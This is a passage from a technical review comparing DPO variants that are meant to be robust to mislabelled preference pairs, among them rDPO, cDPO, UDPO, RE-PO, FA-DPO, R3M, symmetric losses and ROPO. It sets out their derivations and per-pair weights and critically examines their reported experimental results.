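rDPO matched training on clean labels throughout, and cDPO ended below plain DPO. The calculation predicts that order. The classifier decides each clean label with no randomness, so the true preference is 1. With 40 percent flips, an ideally fitted DPO model gives the better review a probability of 0.60, and cDPO with ε = 0.4 gives it 0.52.

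The set-up suited rDPO in almost every respect. The flips were uniform, and the experimenters knew the flip rate because they had introduced the flips themselves. The true preference was 1, so the margin on a correct label should keep growing. Training ran for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, which is only 1.6 passes over the 10,000 training pairs, so the model had little time to memorise wrong labels.

Smoothing did better when the team trained a reward model on the flipped pairs and then tuned the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary reward loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. The correction still scored higher than smoothing, but this time it did not recover all of the reward lost to the flips.

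The team tested the methods on real annotations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, whose flip rate is unknown. They trained rDPO with ε set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, found that 0.1 worked best, and ran cDPO with the same value. They then measured how much each method improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. With GPT-2 large, the improvement was 24.3 percent for rDPO, 22.2 percent for DPO and 18.3 percent for cDPO. With the larger Llama-2-7b, it was 51.2, 45.8 and 39.2 percent, respectively. The ranking was the same for both models, although a different language model judged each. But the team tuned ε only for rDPO, and cDPO might have done better with a different value. rDPO's lead over DPO on GPT-2 large was also only about two points.

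### What happens when ε is wrong

rDPO recovers the true preference only if the ε in the loss matches the rate in the data. The next table keeps the real flip rate at 0.2 and varies the assumed one. Each entry is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), the probability at which the loss aims.

| Assumed ε | True preference 0.60 | True preference 0.90 | True preference 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
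| 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.24 |

If the estimated flip rate is too low, part of the shrinkage remains, but the result is still closer to the truth than plain DPO's. If it is too high, the target for clear preferences rises above 1, and the margin grows for as long as training lasts. It is therefore safer to choose a value at the low end of the range the evidence supports.

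### Ways to estimate ε

A team can try several values of ε and keep the one that does best on held-out pairs, as Chowdhury and colleagues did, using accuracy on part of the test set. But accuracy is a poor guide to ε because it depends only on which response has the higher reward, and with enough data DPO, cDPO and rDPO rank every pair the same way. Differences in accuracy therefore reflect how well each setting works with limited data, and the best setting may not be the real flip rate. The DPO loss on held-out pairs is a worse guide, because it is lowest for a model that predicts the recorded labels, errors included, and so favours ε = 0. Recorded labels with one vote per pair are not enough to determine the flip rate without further assumptions. If 74 percent of labels favour one response, the true preference could be 0.9 with 20 percent of labels flipped, or 0.74 with none flipped. The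 team needs held-out labels that it trusts, or a reliable judge to compare the tuned models.

It can also have experts relabel a random sample. If experts disagree with 80 of 400 labels, the estimated flip rate is 0.20, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.16 to 0.24. For a true preference of 0.9, using the ends of that interval would give fitted probabilities of 0.85 and 0.96, which is tolerable. For a true preference of 0.99, the upper end gives a target above 1. Experts' own mistakes also inflate the estimate. If they err on 5 percent of pairs and the real flip rate is 20 percent, they will disagree with 23 percent of the labels.

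Duplicate labels are a cheaper source, since they need no experts. Two annotators who err independently at the same rate disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2,

where A is the agreement rate. The 73 percent agreement among OpenAI's labellers then implies an ε of about 0.16, provided that every disagreement is an error. But suppose instead that the labellers made no errors and that people's preferences on every pair simply split 84 to 16. Two labellers would still agree 73 percent of the time. rDPO with ε = 0.16 would then aim at a probability of 1 on every pair, and turn ordinary differences of taste into certainty.

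These methods can differ widely, as they do on the Anthropic data. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowd workers on about 37 percent of comparisons, but rDPO worked best with ε set to 0.1. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in taste that the disagreement rate counts as error. Some may also arise because a large ε harms training on a finite dataset, in which case the best ε for training is lower than the real flip rate.

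All these methods except blind tuning rely on expert labels, repeated labels or a trusted judge, which are the ordinary tools of annotation quality control. A team that adopts rDPO to avoid checking its labels therefore still has to check some of them. It may only need to check a small share, since 400 checks cover 0.4 percent of a dataset of 100,000 pairs. But that sample gives only an average flip rate, so a team that suspects the rate varies by topic or annotator needs a sample for each.

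### Software support

TRL controls rDPO with two settings, the loss type and label_smoothing. According to Hugging Face, the loss type defaults to "sigmoid", which is plain DPO, and "robust" selects rDPO. The label_smoothing setting holds ε, accepts values from 0 up to but not including 0.5, and defaults to 0. A team that selects "robust" and leaves ε at its default therefore trains with plain DPO. The name label_smoothing is misleading for rDPO, which does the reverse of smoothing. In the 2024 version, label_smoothing produced cDPO under the default loss, so two scripts that differed only in loss type corrected the margin in opposite directions.

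Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes a recipe based on the 2024 paper, with ε = 0.1, β = 0.1, batches of 16 pairs and a learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate is a thousand times TRL's default for DPO, so copying it for a large model is risky, particularly with a loss that has no lower limit. The ε of 0.1 was the best of four settings on one dataset, which is weak evidence of the error rate in other data.

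A team can add cDPO to the current TRL with a few lines of code. Hugging Face's *Training customization* guide explains how to replace the trainer's loss function while keeping the rest of the pipeline. The DPO loss in torchtune, a fine-tuning library from PyTorch, follows an older TRL implementation and has a label_smoothing setting, also 0 by default.

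## Adding label errors to the Bradley–Terry model

rDPO corrects the loss so that errors cancel on average. Another approach corrects the model of the annotator. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator becomes almost infallible as the gap in reward grows, but real annotators misread prompts and click the wrong button on easy pairs too. Building those errors into the model, with probability ε, gives the exact loss that cDPO bounds from above:

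L = −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

This is the mixture likelihood.

### From lapse rates to language models

The idea comes from psychophysics, which studies how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. In a typical experiment, an observer says which of two stimuli is stronger. The share of correct answers rises from 50 percent, when there is no difference, towards 100 percent as the difference grows. It never reaches 100 percent because observers sometimes blink, lose attention or press the wrong key, which psychophysicists call lapses. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains that the observer guesses on a lapse, and so is right half the time. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the example of a 5 percent lapse rate, which lowers the ceiling to 97.5 percent. In the terms used here, that is a flip rate of 0.025, half the lapse rate.

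Leaving lapses out of the model distorts the whole curve. Suppose the fitted curve predicts a wrong answer to a very clear stimulus once in 1,000 trials, and the observer slips. That answer adds 6.9 to the loss, and the fit flattens the curve to reduce that loss. If the model includes a 5 percent lapse rate, the same answer adds only 3.7. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* therefore fits the lapse rate, between 0 and 10 percent, together with the rest of the curve, while *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* fixes it at 2 percent.

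Nobody can tell from the data which answers were lapses, but the error rate on very easy trials shows how common lapses are. Some experimenters include "catch trials" to measure this. Gold questions could do the same for preference data, if every careful reader would agree on the answers. The measured rate applies to the rest of the data only if people lapse as often on hard pairs as on easy ones, which is again the assumption of uniform flips.

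Christiano and colleagues brought the lapse rate into preference learning in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained agents on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. They assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, which makes ε 0.05. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they didn't explain this figure, and tests a version that learns the constant from the data by cross-validation. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, uses the same kind of error to generate data. One of its simulated teachers finds the clip with the higher true reward and then reverses the answer with probability ε. The DPO loss of 2023 has no term for label errors.

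Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, arrived at the mixture likelihood by a different route. They started from the distorted margin that an ideal model learns from flipped labels. If the true margin is z and a = ε/(1 − ε), the distorted margin is

log[(e^z + a)/(1 + ae^z)].

One could train an ordinary reward model and undo the distortion afterwards, but the formula converts the margin between two responses, and reinforcement learning needs a score for each response on its own. They therefore put the distorted margin inside the ordinary loss, so that z itself comes out undistorted. After simplification and without a constant, the loss is

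L = −log[(e^z + a)/(e^z + 1)].

They call it the unbiased reward model (URM) loss when z comes from a reward model and unbiased DPO (UDPO) when z is the DPO margin. They drop the constant log(1 + a), which doesn't affect training, so this is the mixture likelihood with an adjustable ε.

### How much weight each pair gets

With unlimited data and the right ε, the mixture likelihood recovers the same preference probability as rDPO. The two differ in how they treat individual pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, show that the mixture multiplies DPO's weight, σ(−z), by

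(1 − 2ε)σ(z) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)].

This factor approaches zero as the margin becomes more negative. For ε = 0.2, the weights are:

| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| +2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| +5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

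Of the four losses, only the mixture gives almost no weight in training to a label that strongly conflicts with the model's prediction. This is because either a bad model or a bad label could explain the conflict, and a bad label becomes more likely as the conflict grows. The weight peaks at one third, at a margin of −0.69, so training concentrates on pairs that the model finds hard to separate.

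The mixture and rDPO are more closely related than they appear in the table. The ratio of their weights is the same at +z and −z, so the mixture's update is rDPO's multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the model separates the two responses more widely, whichever of them the label favours. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the labels are wrong and the model favours every better response by a margin of 2, wrong labels account for 40 percent of the total weight under both losses, compared with 65 percent under DPO. Both losses push the model towards the better response, but the mixture does so more slowly, with a net push of 0.02 compared with 0.12 under rDPO.

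The low weight on disputed pairs also applies when the label is correct and the model is wrong. At a margin of −5, a correct label gets the same weight of 0.02 as a mistaken one, so the model may never correct its error. The protection against wrong labels is also weak at the start of DPO training, when the model and the reference model are identical and every margin is zero. Every pair then has a weight of 0.30, and wrong labels count as much as right ones until the model has learned enough from the correctly labeled majority to give them negative margins.

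The mixture also has no stopping margin. Its loss keeps falling as z grows, so a large network can still memorise a wrong label, but doing so reduces the loss less than under DPO. At ε = 0.2, moving one pair from a very negative to a very positive margin can lower the mixture loss by at most 1.39, whereas the possible reduction under DPO is unlimited.

### The UDPO experiments

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the losses on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, using the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise. They reversed 0, 20 or 40 percent of the training labels at random, in addition to any existing errors. They then used GPT-5 to compare each tuned model's responses to 1,000 test prompts with those of the same model before preference training. The averages below cover both datasets and all three flip rates.

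| Loss | Llama, HH, 0% | Llama, HH, 40% | Llama, TL;DR, 0% | Llama, TL;DR, 40% | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 56.1 | 71.4 | 65.9 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 57.0 | 70.7 | 63.6 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 69.3 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 77.3 | 84.7 | 74.5 |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 85.3 | 76.6 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 77.2 | 85.9 | 79.4 |

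UDPO beat DPO by about 14 points on average for both models. It led rDPO by 4.9 points on Qwen but only 1.2 on Llama, and Dr.DPO, which gives more weight to pairs with a low loss, was even closer. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 85 percent has a standard error of about one point, so the top three methods aren't clearly separated on Llama. The comparison was otherwise fair to the older losses, because the team tuned each method separately at each flip rate.

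Label errors probably don't explain all of DPO's deficit. IPO doesn't correct for label errors, yet it beat DPO by 14 points on TL;DR before the team flipped any labels. Every loss used the same learning rate and three passes over the data, and those settings may have suited DPO badly. For UDPO, the team tried a values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to flip rates (ε) of 0.29, 0.38 and 0.44. In two of the three conditions, UDPO therefore did well with an ε far above the rate of flips the team had added.

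UDPO also led in several smaller tests. On UltraFeedback, it scored 74.3 percent with Llama-3.1-8B, against 65.4 for DPO and 72.1 for rDPO, and with Qwen-3-14B it scored 73.0 against DPO's 65.7. When labels were flipped at an average rate of 40 percent, mostly on pairs with similar reward scores, Qwen-3-1.7B scored 68.0 with UDPO, 63.7 with rDPO and 56.4 with DPO. Three people also judged 100 prompts from one condition, and UDPO led DPO by 5 points in their judgments, compared with 9 points in GPT-5's.

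To test the reward models, the team had the untuned language model write 20 responses to each prompt and let the reward model pick one. On Llama-3.2-3B, the picks beat the untuned model's default response 79.4 percent of the time with URM, 75.5 percent with the ordinary loss, and 75.7 percent with either label smoothing or the rDPO correction. On Qwen-3-1.7B, the win rates were 70.1 percent for URM, 63.9 for the ordinary loss, 65.0 for label smoothing and 65.9 for the rDPO correction. In full reinforcement learning with 40 percent of labels flipped, the Qwen model trained on URM's scores won 56.5 percent of comparisons on HH-RLHF, compared with 48.5 percent for the one trained on an ordinary reward model's scores.

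### Is it safe to overestimate the flip rate?

Wang, Liu and colleagues claim that their loss keeps the right solution whenever the assumed flip rate is at least as high as the real one. If true, this would remove rDPO's main practical difficulty, since a team could choose a high ε instead of measuring the flip rate. The researchers recommend a = 0.8, which assumes that 44 percent of labels are wrong.

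The proof assumes that everybody would choose the better response if nobody made errors. The correct margin is then infinite, so the loss can't make the margin too large. Most preferences, however, would not be unanimous even without errors. As with rDPO, the margin grows without limit when more than a share 1 − ε of the recorded labels favour a response, where ε is the assumed flip rate. The same threshold appears in the paper's proof that the loss ranks responses correctly.

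With an assumed ε of 0.4, the fitted preference goes to certainty for any pair whose recorded labels agree more than 60 percent of the time. The next table gives the true preference above which this happens.

| Assumed ε | No real flips | Real flip rate 0.1 | Real flip rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

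Suppose two-thirds of users prefer short answers and a third prefer long ones. With clean labels and the recommended setting of ε, an ideally trained model would predict that all users prefer short answers. It would still rank the responses correctly, so overestimating ε is harmless if only the rankings matter. It is harmful when the strength of a preference also matters, as in DPO, where the margin determines how often the tuned model produces each kind of answer. Win rates don't measure this harm, because a model that always gives the majority's choice scores at least as well as one that varies its answers.

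Limited training reduces the problem. The mixture's weight shrinks as the margin grows, so the margin of a correctly labelled pair rises more and more slowly. With an assumed ε of 0.4, rDPO gives every pair a weight of at least 2 throughout training, while the mixture's weight at that setting never exceeds 0.10. Training with small weights may barely change the model, so the team also tested a version that rescales the loss to make the largest weight 1. At a = 0.8, this means multiplying the loss by 18. The rescaled version did best with large values of a, while plain UDPO was more sensitive to the choice of a.

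The paper extends its claim to example-dependent errors by setting ε above the highest flip rate of any pair. That argument still relies on the assumption that true preferences are certain, and it fails if annotators get some kinds of pair wrong more than half the time. The alternative is to let ε vary from pair to pair.

### A separate flip rate for each annotator

In 2013, Xi Chen and colleagues introduced Crowd-BT, which ranks items from crowd workers' comparisons by adding an error rate for each worker to the Bradley–Terry model. The error rates and the items' scores depend on each other, because knowing the scores would show which workers often contradict them, and knowing the error rates would make it possible to compute better scores. Dawid and Skene had solved a similar problem for ordinary labels in 1979 with expectation–maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating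 the two unknowns.

*RE-PO* applies this to language models. Write ε_k for the flip rate of annotator k. The first step holds the model and the flip rates fixed and computes the probability that each label is correct:

w = (1 − ε_k)σ(z) / [(1 − ε_k)σ(z) + ε_kσ(−z)].

Suppose the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.05. The label is then correct with probability 0.32 if the annotator's flip rate is 0.1, and with probability 0.07 if the flip rate is 0.4.

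The second step holds these probabilities fixed and trains the language model on the soft-label loss, with w as the target for each pair. It then sets each annotator's flip rate to one minus the average w of that annotator's labels. An annotator whose labels are correct with an average probability of 0.85 gets a flip rate of 0.15. The practical version adjusts the rates a little after each batch to avoid a pass through the whole dataset after every update.

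The weight on a pair is w − σ(z), which equals the mixture's weight in the earlier table when the flip rate is 0.2. This weight is positive for any flip rate below one half, so a suspect label loses nearly all its influence but never counts as its opposite. The formulas therefore don't support the claim in *RE-PO* that training on a label with a very low w moves the model towards the opposite preference.

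The main experiments used preference data built from UltraFeedback prompts. The data doesn't identify annotators, so the team treated all labels as the work of one annotator, and the method learned only a single ε. The benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares responses with those of a reference model and the score is adjusted for length. With Mistral-7B, the method scored 35.5 percent, against 28.5 for DPO, 29.7 for label smoothing and 28.1 for rDPO. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 44.1, against 40.8 for DPO, 41.3 for label smoothing and 37.3 for rDPO. The team also added the method to three other preference losses. It improved on the plain loss in all eight combinations of loss and model, but label smoothing scored higher than the method in two of them.

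The size of the gain depends on the initial flip rate and how quickly it is updated. Mistral-7B scored 35.5 with an initial flip rate of 0.1. Starting at 0.01, 0.25 or 0.45 gave scores between 30.9 and 31.4, and updating the flip rate more slowly gave about 30. All of these beat DPO, but by 2 or 3 points instead of 7. The headline result uses the settings that scored best on this measure.

The team tested separate flip rates for each annotator on MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 human annotators. The score rose from 28.8 with plain DPO to 31.8 for Mistral-7B, and from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama-3-8B. Most annotators ended with a flip rate near zero and a minority with a much higher one. That minority may include people who simply hold uncommon views. Plain DPO was the only baseline on this dataset, so the results don't show whether 227 flip rates work better than one.

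The method's estimated flip rates provably converge to the real ones, but only if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences, which is what training is supposed to achieve. To test how much this matters, the team added known amounts of noise to data from one or two simulated annotators and trained a half-billion-parameter model. The estimates stayed close to the real rates. But if the model memorised the labels, the estimated flip rates would fall towards zero, as they do in the pair-by-pair smoothing of Huang and colleagues.

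Individual values of w can also help a team find bad data. In one UltraFeedback prompt, a user asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both responses began with the right number. The rejected one added a line of explanation, while the chosen one invented further questions and answered some of them wrongly. The method gave this label a 4 percent chance of being correct.

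### A separate flip rate for each pair

An annotator may label cookery questions reliably but guess on tax law. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues, 2019) handled this for ordinary text labels with a network that predicts from the example and the annotator's identity whether a label is reliable. Preference datasets often lack annotator identities, so Xu and colleagues' method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), predicts the flip rate from the pair alone.

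The predictor is a logistic regression on the responses' length, their perplexity under the language model, and the reward that DPO implicitly assigns them. For each, it uses the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them. Long, convoluted or nearly equal responses are harder to judge, so these features should indicate where annotators are more likely to make mistakes. Swapping the two responses leaves every feature unchanged, so the predictor can estimate how error-prone a pair is but not which response is better.

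FA-DPO replaces ε in the mixture likelihood with a flip rate predicted for each pair. Training begins with ordinary DPO and then alternates between updating the predictor and updating the language model. Unlike UDPO, FA-DPO allows flip rates above one half. A pair with a predicted rate of 0.5 gets no weight, as if a filter had removed it. At a rate of 0.8 and a margin of zero, the weight is −0.30, so training pushes the model towards the rejected response, as relabelling would. The same loss can therefore filter some pairs and relabel others, provided the predicted flip rates are accurate.

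Allowing such high rates creates an ambiguity, because a model with preference probability p and flip rate ε gives the recorded label the same probability as a model with 1 − p and 1 − ε. The data alone therefore can't distinguish a mostly correct dataset from a mostly reversed one. The initial round of DPO resolves this by starting the model in agreement with the labels. In an experiment with 20 percent of labels flipped, the model ranked 97 to 99 percent of clean test pairs correctly with this initial round and 77 to 85 percent without it.

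Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with up to 40 percent of labels flipped. They report accuracy on clean test pairs and the win rate against the model before preference training. These are the results on UltraFeedback:

| Model and added flips | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, 0% | 68.2 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
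| Pythia-1B, 40% | 51.9 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20% | 73.9 | 78.8 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 65.0 | 78.9 | 56.1 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, 40% | 62.1 | 78.5 | 35.4 | 59.0 |

With 40 percent of labels flipped, cDPO and rDPO were at most slightly more accurate than DPO on all three models, and rDPO was worse on two of them. FA-DPO was as accurate on Llama with 40 percent of labels flipped as with 20 percent. On HH_Golden, a version of the Anthropic data with a wide quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, FA-DPO's accuracy with Pythia-1B was still 98.8 percent when 40 percent of labels were flipped, while DPO's had fallen to 58.6 percent.

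The design of the test favoured FA-DPO. The team chose which labels to flip with a randomly initialised logistic model of the same kinds of features, reversing every label whose score passed a threshold. The errors therefore followed a simple rule that a logistic regression could learn. The team made the task somewhat harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features in these runs, but its predictions still matched the flips closely. Human errors may not follow such a rule. On UltraFeedback with only its original errors, FA-DPO improved accuracy by about 5 points and left the win rate unchanged.

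### Treating errors as rare outliers

Instead of predicting which pairs are error-prone, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let each pair have its own unexplained bias. Their method, R3M, adds a shift δ to the margin of each pair, so that the probability of the recorded label becomes σ(z + δ). A large positive shift means that the annotator chose this response for reasons unrelated to its reward. If shifts were free, they could explain every label and the model would learn nothing, so the loss charges λ for each unit of shift:

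L = −log σ(z + δ) + λ|δ|.

This kind of penalty sets most shifts to exactly zero, which expresses the assumption that errors are rare. For a given margin, the best shift has a simple formula:

δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − z, 0}.

With λ = 0.3, the threshold log(1/λ − 1) is 0.85. A pair with a larger margin has no shift and gets the ordinary DPO weight. For a pair with a smaller margin, the shift raises z + δ to 0.85, which gives a weight of 0.3. R3M thus caps the weight of every pair at λ. A disputed pair at a margin of −5 gets a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.99 under DPO and 0.02 under the mixture at ε = 0.2. In the running example, with a fifth of the labels wrong and margins of 2, the cap lowers the wrong labels' share of the weight from 65 to 39 percent.

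Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the reward error that contains a term proportional to s/n, the share of pairs with errors. The bound shrinks to zero only if that share does, so it doesn't guarantee that the reward error vanishes as a dataset grows if a fifth of the labels stay wrong. It also doesn't show that R3M is better than ordinary training, because the theorem sets the penalty to 1/n on a loss averaged over n pairs, which amounts to λ = 1 in the formula above. At that value every shift is zero and R3M reduces to the standard loss.

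The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. The team trained Llama-2 7B on HH-RLHF dialogues and Reddit summaries without adding any label errors, and Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' responses with the untuned model's on 800 prompts. As a filtering baseline, they trained a first DPO model, dropped the pairs with low margins and trained again, which took twice the compute.

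| Method | Dialogue win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9 | 57.7 |
| DPO after filtering | 55.1 | 62.6 |
| R3M with DPO | 64.1 | 62.1 |

R3M scored more than 4 points above DPO on both tasks. Filtering matched R3M on summaries but scored almost 5 points below plain DPO on dialogue, where it may have removed too many good pairs. R3M assigned positive shifts to 10.8 percent of the summary pairs and 1.2 percent of the dialogue pairs, and Claude 3 agreed with the labels on those pairs less often than with the labels on the rest. These shares depend on the choice of λ, so they aren't error rates.

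The team used simulated robots to control the kind of label error. On three tasks, they measured each method's return as a fraction of the return achievable with the true reward. When errors were more likely on close pairs, R3M raised this fraction from 0.53 to 0.66 for a four-legged robot at the highest noise level. In the hardest test, the team reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest reward differences, up to a quarter of the data. With a quarter reversed, R3M reached 0.26 on the same task and the standard loss reached 0.21, so neither produced a useful policy.

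## Losses that reduce the weight of disputed pairs

The mixture likelihood and its relatives contain a flip rate, which a team has to state or estimate. Another family of losses has no flip rate and instead reduces the weight of pairs that the model in training fits badly, usually as measured by its margin. A team can use these losses without knowing how many labels are wrong, but it usually has to choose some other number that controls how much they reduce the weight of disputed pairs.

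### Symmetric losses

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K at every margin z. One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = σ(−z), which is the probability that the model assigns to the reverse of the recorded label. Here K is 1. If uniform flips reverse a share ε of the labels, the average loss on a pair becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε[K − ℓ(z)]
= (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

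When ε is below one half, flips only multiply the average loss by a positive constant and add another constant. The model with the lowest average loss on flipped labels therefore also has the lowest average loss on clean labels. This holds even if the model is too simple to fit every preference, whereas the earlier guarantee that DPO ranks pairs correctly assumed an ideally fitted model.

The logistic loss in DPO fails the condition because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) rises from 1.39 at a margin of zero to 5.01 at a margin of 5. Flips therefore add a term, εz, that penalises large margins. cDPO adds the same term on purpose.

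Symmetry also limits the weight of a wrong label, since differentiating the condition shows that a pair has the same weight at +z as at −z. For the sigmoid loss, this weight is σ(z)σ(−z), which is 0.25 at zero, 0.105 at ±2 and 0.007 at ±5. In the running example, wrong labels therefore account for exactly a fifth of the total weight, equal to their share of the data, compared with 65 percent under DPO.

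A model trained with the sigmoid loss does not learn how strong a preference is. If people prefer a response with probability p, the average loss is p − (2p − 1)σ(z), which keeps falling as z grows whenever p is above one half. Training therefore pushes the model toward certainty whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. The mixture likelihood has the same defect when a team overestimates the flip rate ε, and it becomes a rescaled sigmoid loss as the assumed rate approaches one half.

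Learning can also be slow with the sigmoid loss. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, it gives each pair half the weight that DPO does. Later, it gives almost no weight to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. The unhinged loss, 1 − z, is also symmetric and has a constant weight of 1, so it gives pairs the model already ranks correctly the same weight as pairs it ranks wrongly.

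Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, compared these losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was the better one. They trained a small network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes, and the table gives its accuracy on test pairs. The ramp loss, another symmetric loss, falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of +1.

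| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (as in DPO) | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

On unflipped labels, the unhinged loss was 12 points behind the logistic loss, but the sigmoid and ramp losses were slightly ahead of it. The team drew the original labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so some favoured the smaller digit even before any were flipped, and 100 passes were enough for a model trained with the logistic loss to memorise those.

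The differences were smaller on language models. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B for one pass over 20,000 pairs and had GPT-4o-mini compare its responses with reference responses. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40 percent of the preference labels lowered the win rate from 60.3 to 55.5 percent for DPO and from 63.3 to 60.7 percent for the sigmoid loss. On HH-RLHF, the win rate fell from 84.5 to 79.6 percent for DPO and from 85.8 to 82.1 percent for the sigmoid loss. rDPO stayed within about half a point of DPO throughout, even though the team gave it the true rate of added flips.

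The paper's example of biased labelling is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. This annotator's error rate is 100% on pairs where GPT-3.5 wrote the better answer, so the guarantee, which requires error rates below one half, does not cover this case.

### ROPO: a robust loss combined with filtering

Liang and colleagues built their method, robust preference optimization (ROPO), from a loss that is mostly sigmoid and a filter that runs during training. The loss adds α parts of the sigmoid loss to one part of the DPO loss and rescales the total so that the largest weight is 1. A pair's weight in the update is

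w = [4α/(1 + α)²] × σ(−z) × [1 + ασ(z)].

The main experiments used α = 14, which gives a weight close to 1 at a margin of zero and 0.39 at a margin of −3. The weight levels off at 0.25 for the most strongly disputed pairs. The DPO part keeps the weight above zero, so the model can still learn from a label that contradicts its current ranking. In the running example, wrongly labeled pairs account for 27 percent of the total weight.

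The DPO part also stops the margin from growing without limit when the labels on similar pairs are divided. Liang and colleagues kept the DPO part partly because a model that is certain about every majority preference could disregard minorities. The protection is modest at α = 14, where an ideally fitted model would turn a preference of 0.60 into 0.89 and one of 0.90 into 0.99.

Training then alternates with filtering:

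1. Train the model on the current pairs with the ROPO loss.
2. Compute every pair's loss and drop the fifth with the highest losses.
3. For each dropped pair, have the model write several new responses to the prompt. Pair each one with both original responses, label the original response as better, and add the new pair with the lowest loss to the data.
4. Train again.

The third step, a form of rejection sampling, keeps prompts in the data when only their labels are suspect. But it also creates labels without checking them, on the assumption that the dataset's responses are better than the model's own.

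Liang and colleagues derive the filter from an optimisation problem. They give each of the N pairs a weight between 0 and 1, require the weights to add up to the number of pairs to keep, and choose the weights and the model together to minimise the total weighted loss. They prove that when no two losses are equal, every optimal weight is either 0 or 1. For a fixed model, the total is a weighted sum, so it is smallest when the pairs with the lowest losses get all the weight. With losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0 and four pairs to keep, the pair with a loss of 2.0 gets a weight of 0. The theorem explains why the procedure drops whole pairs, but it does not show that the dropped labels are wrong.

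Giving a pair a weight of zero filters it out during training. Unlike filtering beforehand, this uses the model being trained to select pairs, not a separate reward model, and the selection can change in the next round. ROPO does not need the flip rate, but it does need a similar number, the share of pairs to drop. Liang and colleagues recommend 20 percent because dropping 20 or 30 percent worked better than dropping 10 percent in their tests, and they link this to published estimates of label noise.

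GPT-4 judged the tuned models' responses against those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, or, for TL;DR, against the dataset's chosen summaries. These are the win rates:

| Model and data | DPO, no added flips | DPO, 40% flips | ROPO, no added flips | ROPO, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 87.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 | 65.8 | 75.4 | 74.0 |
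| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 | 44.7 | 55.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8 | 35.2 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

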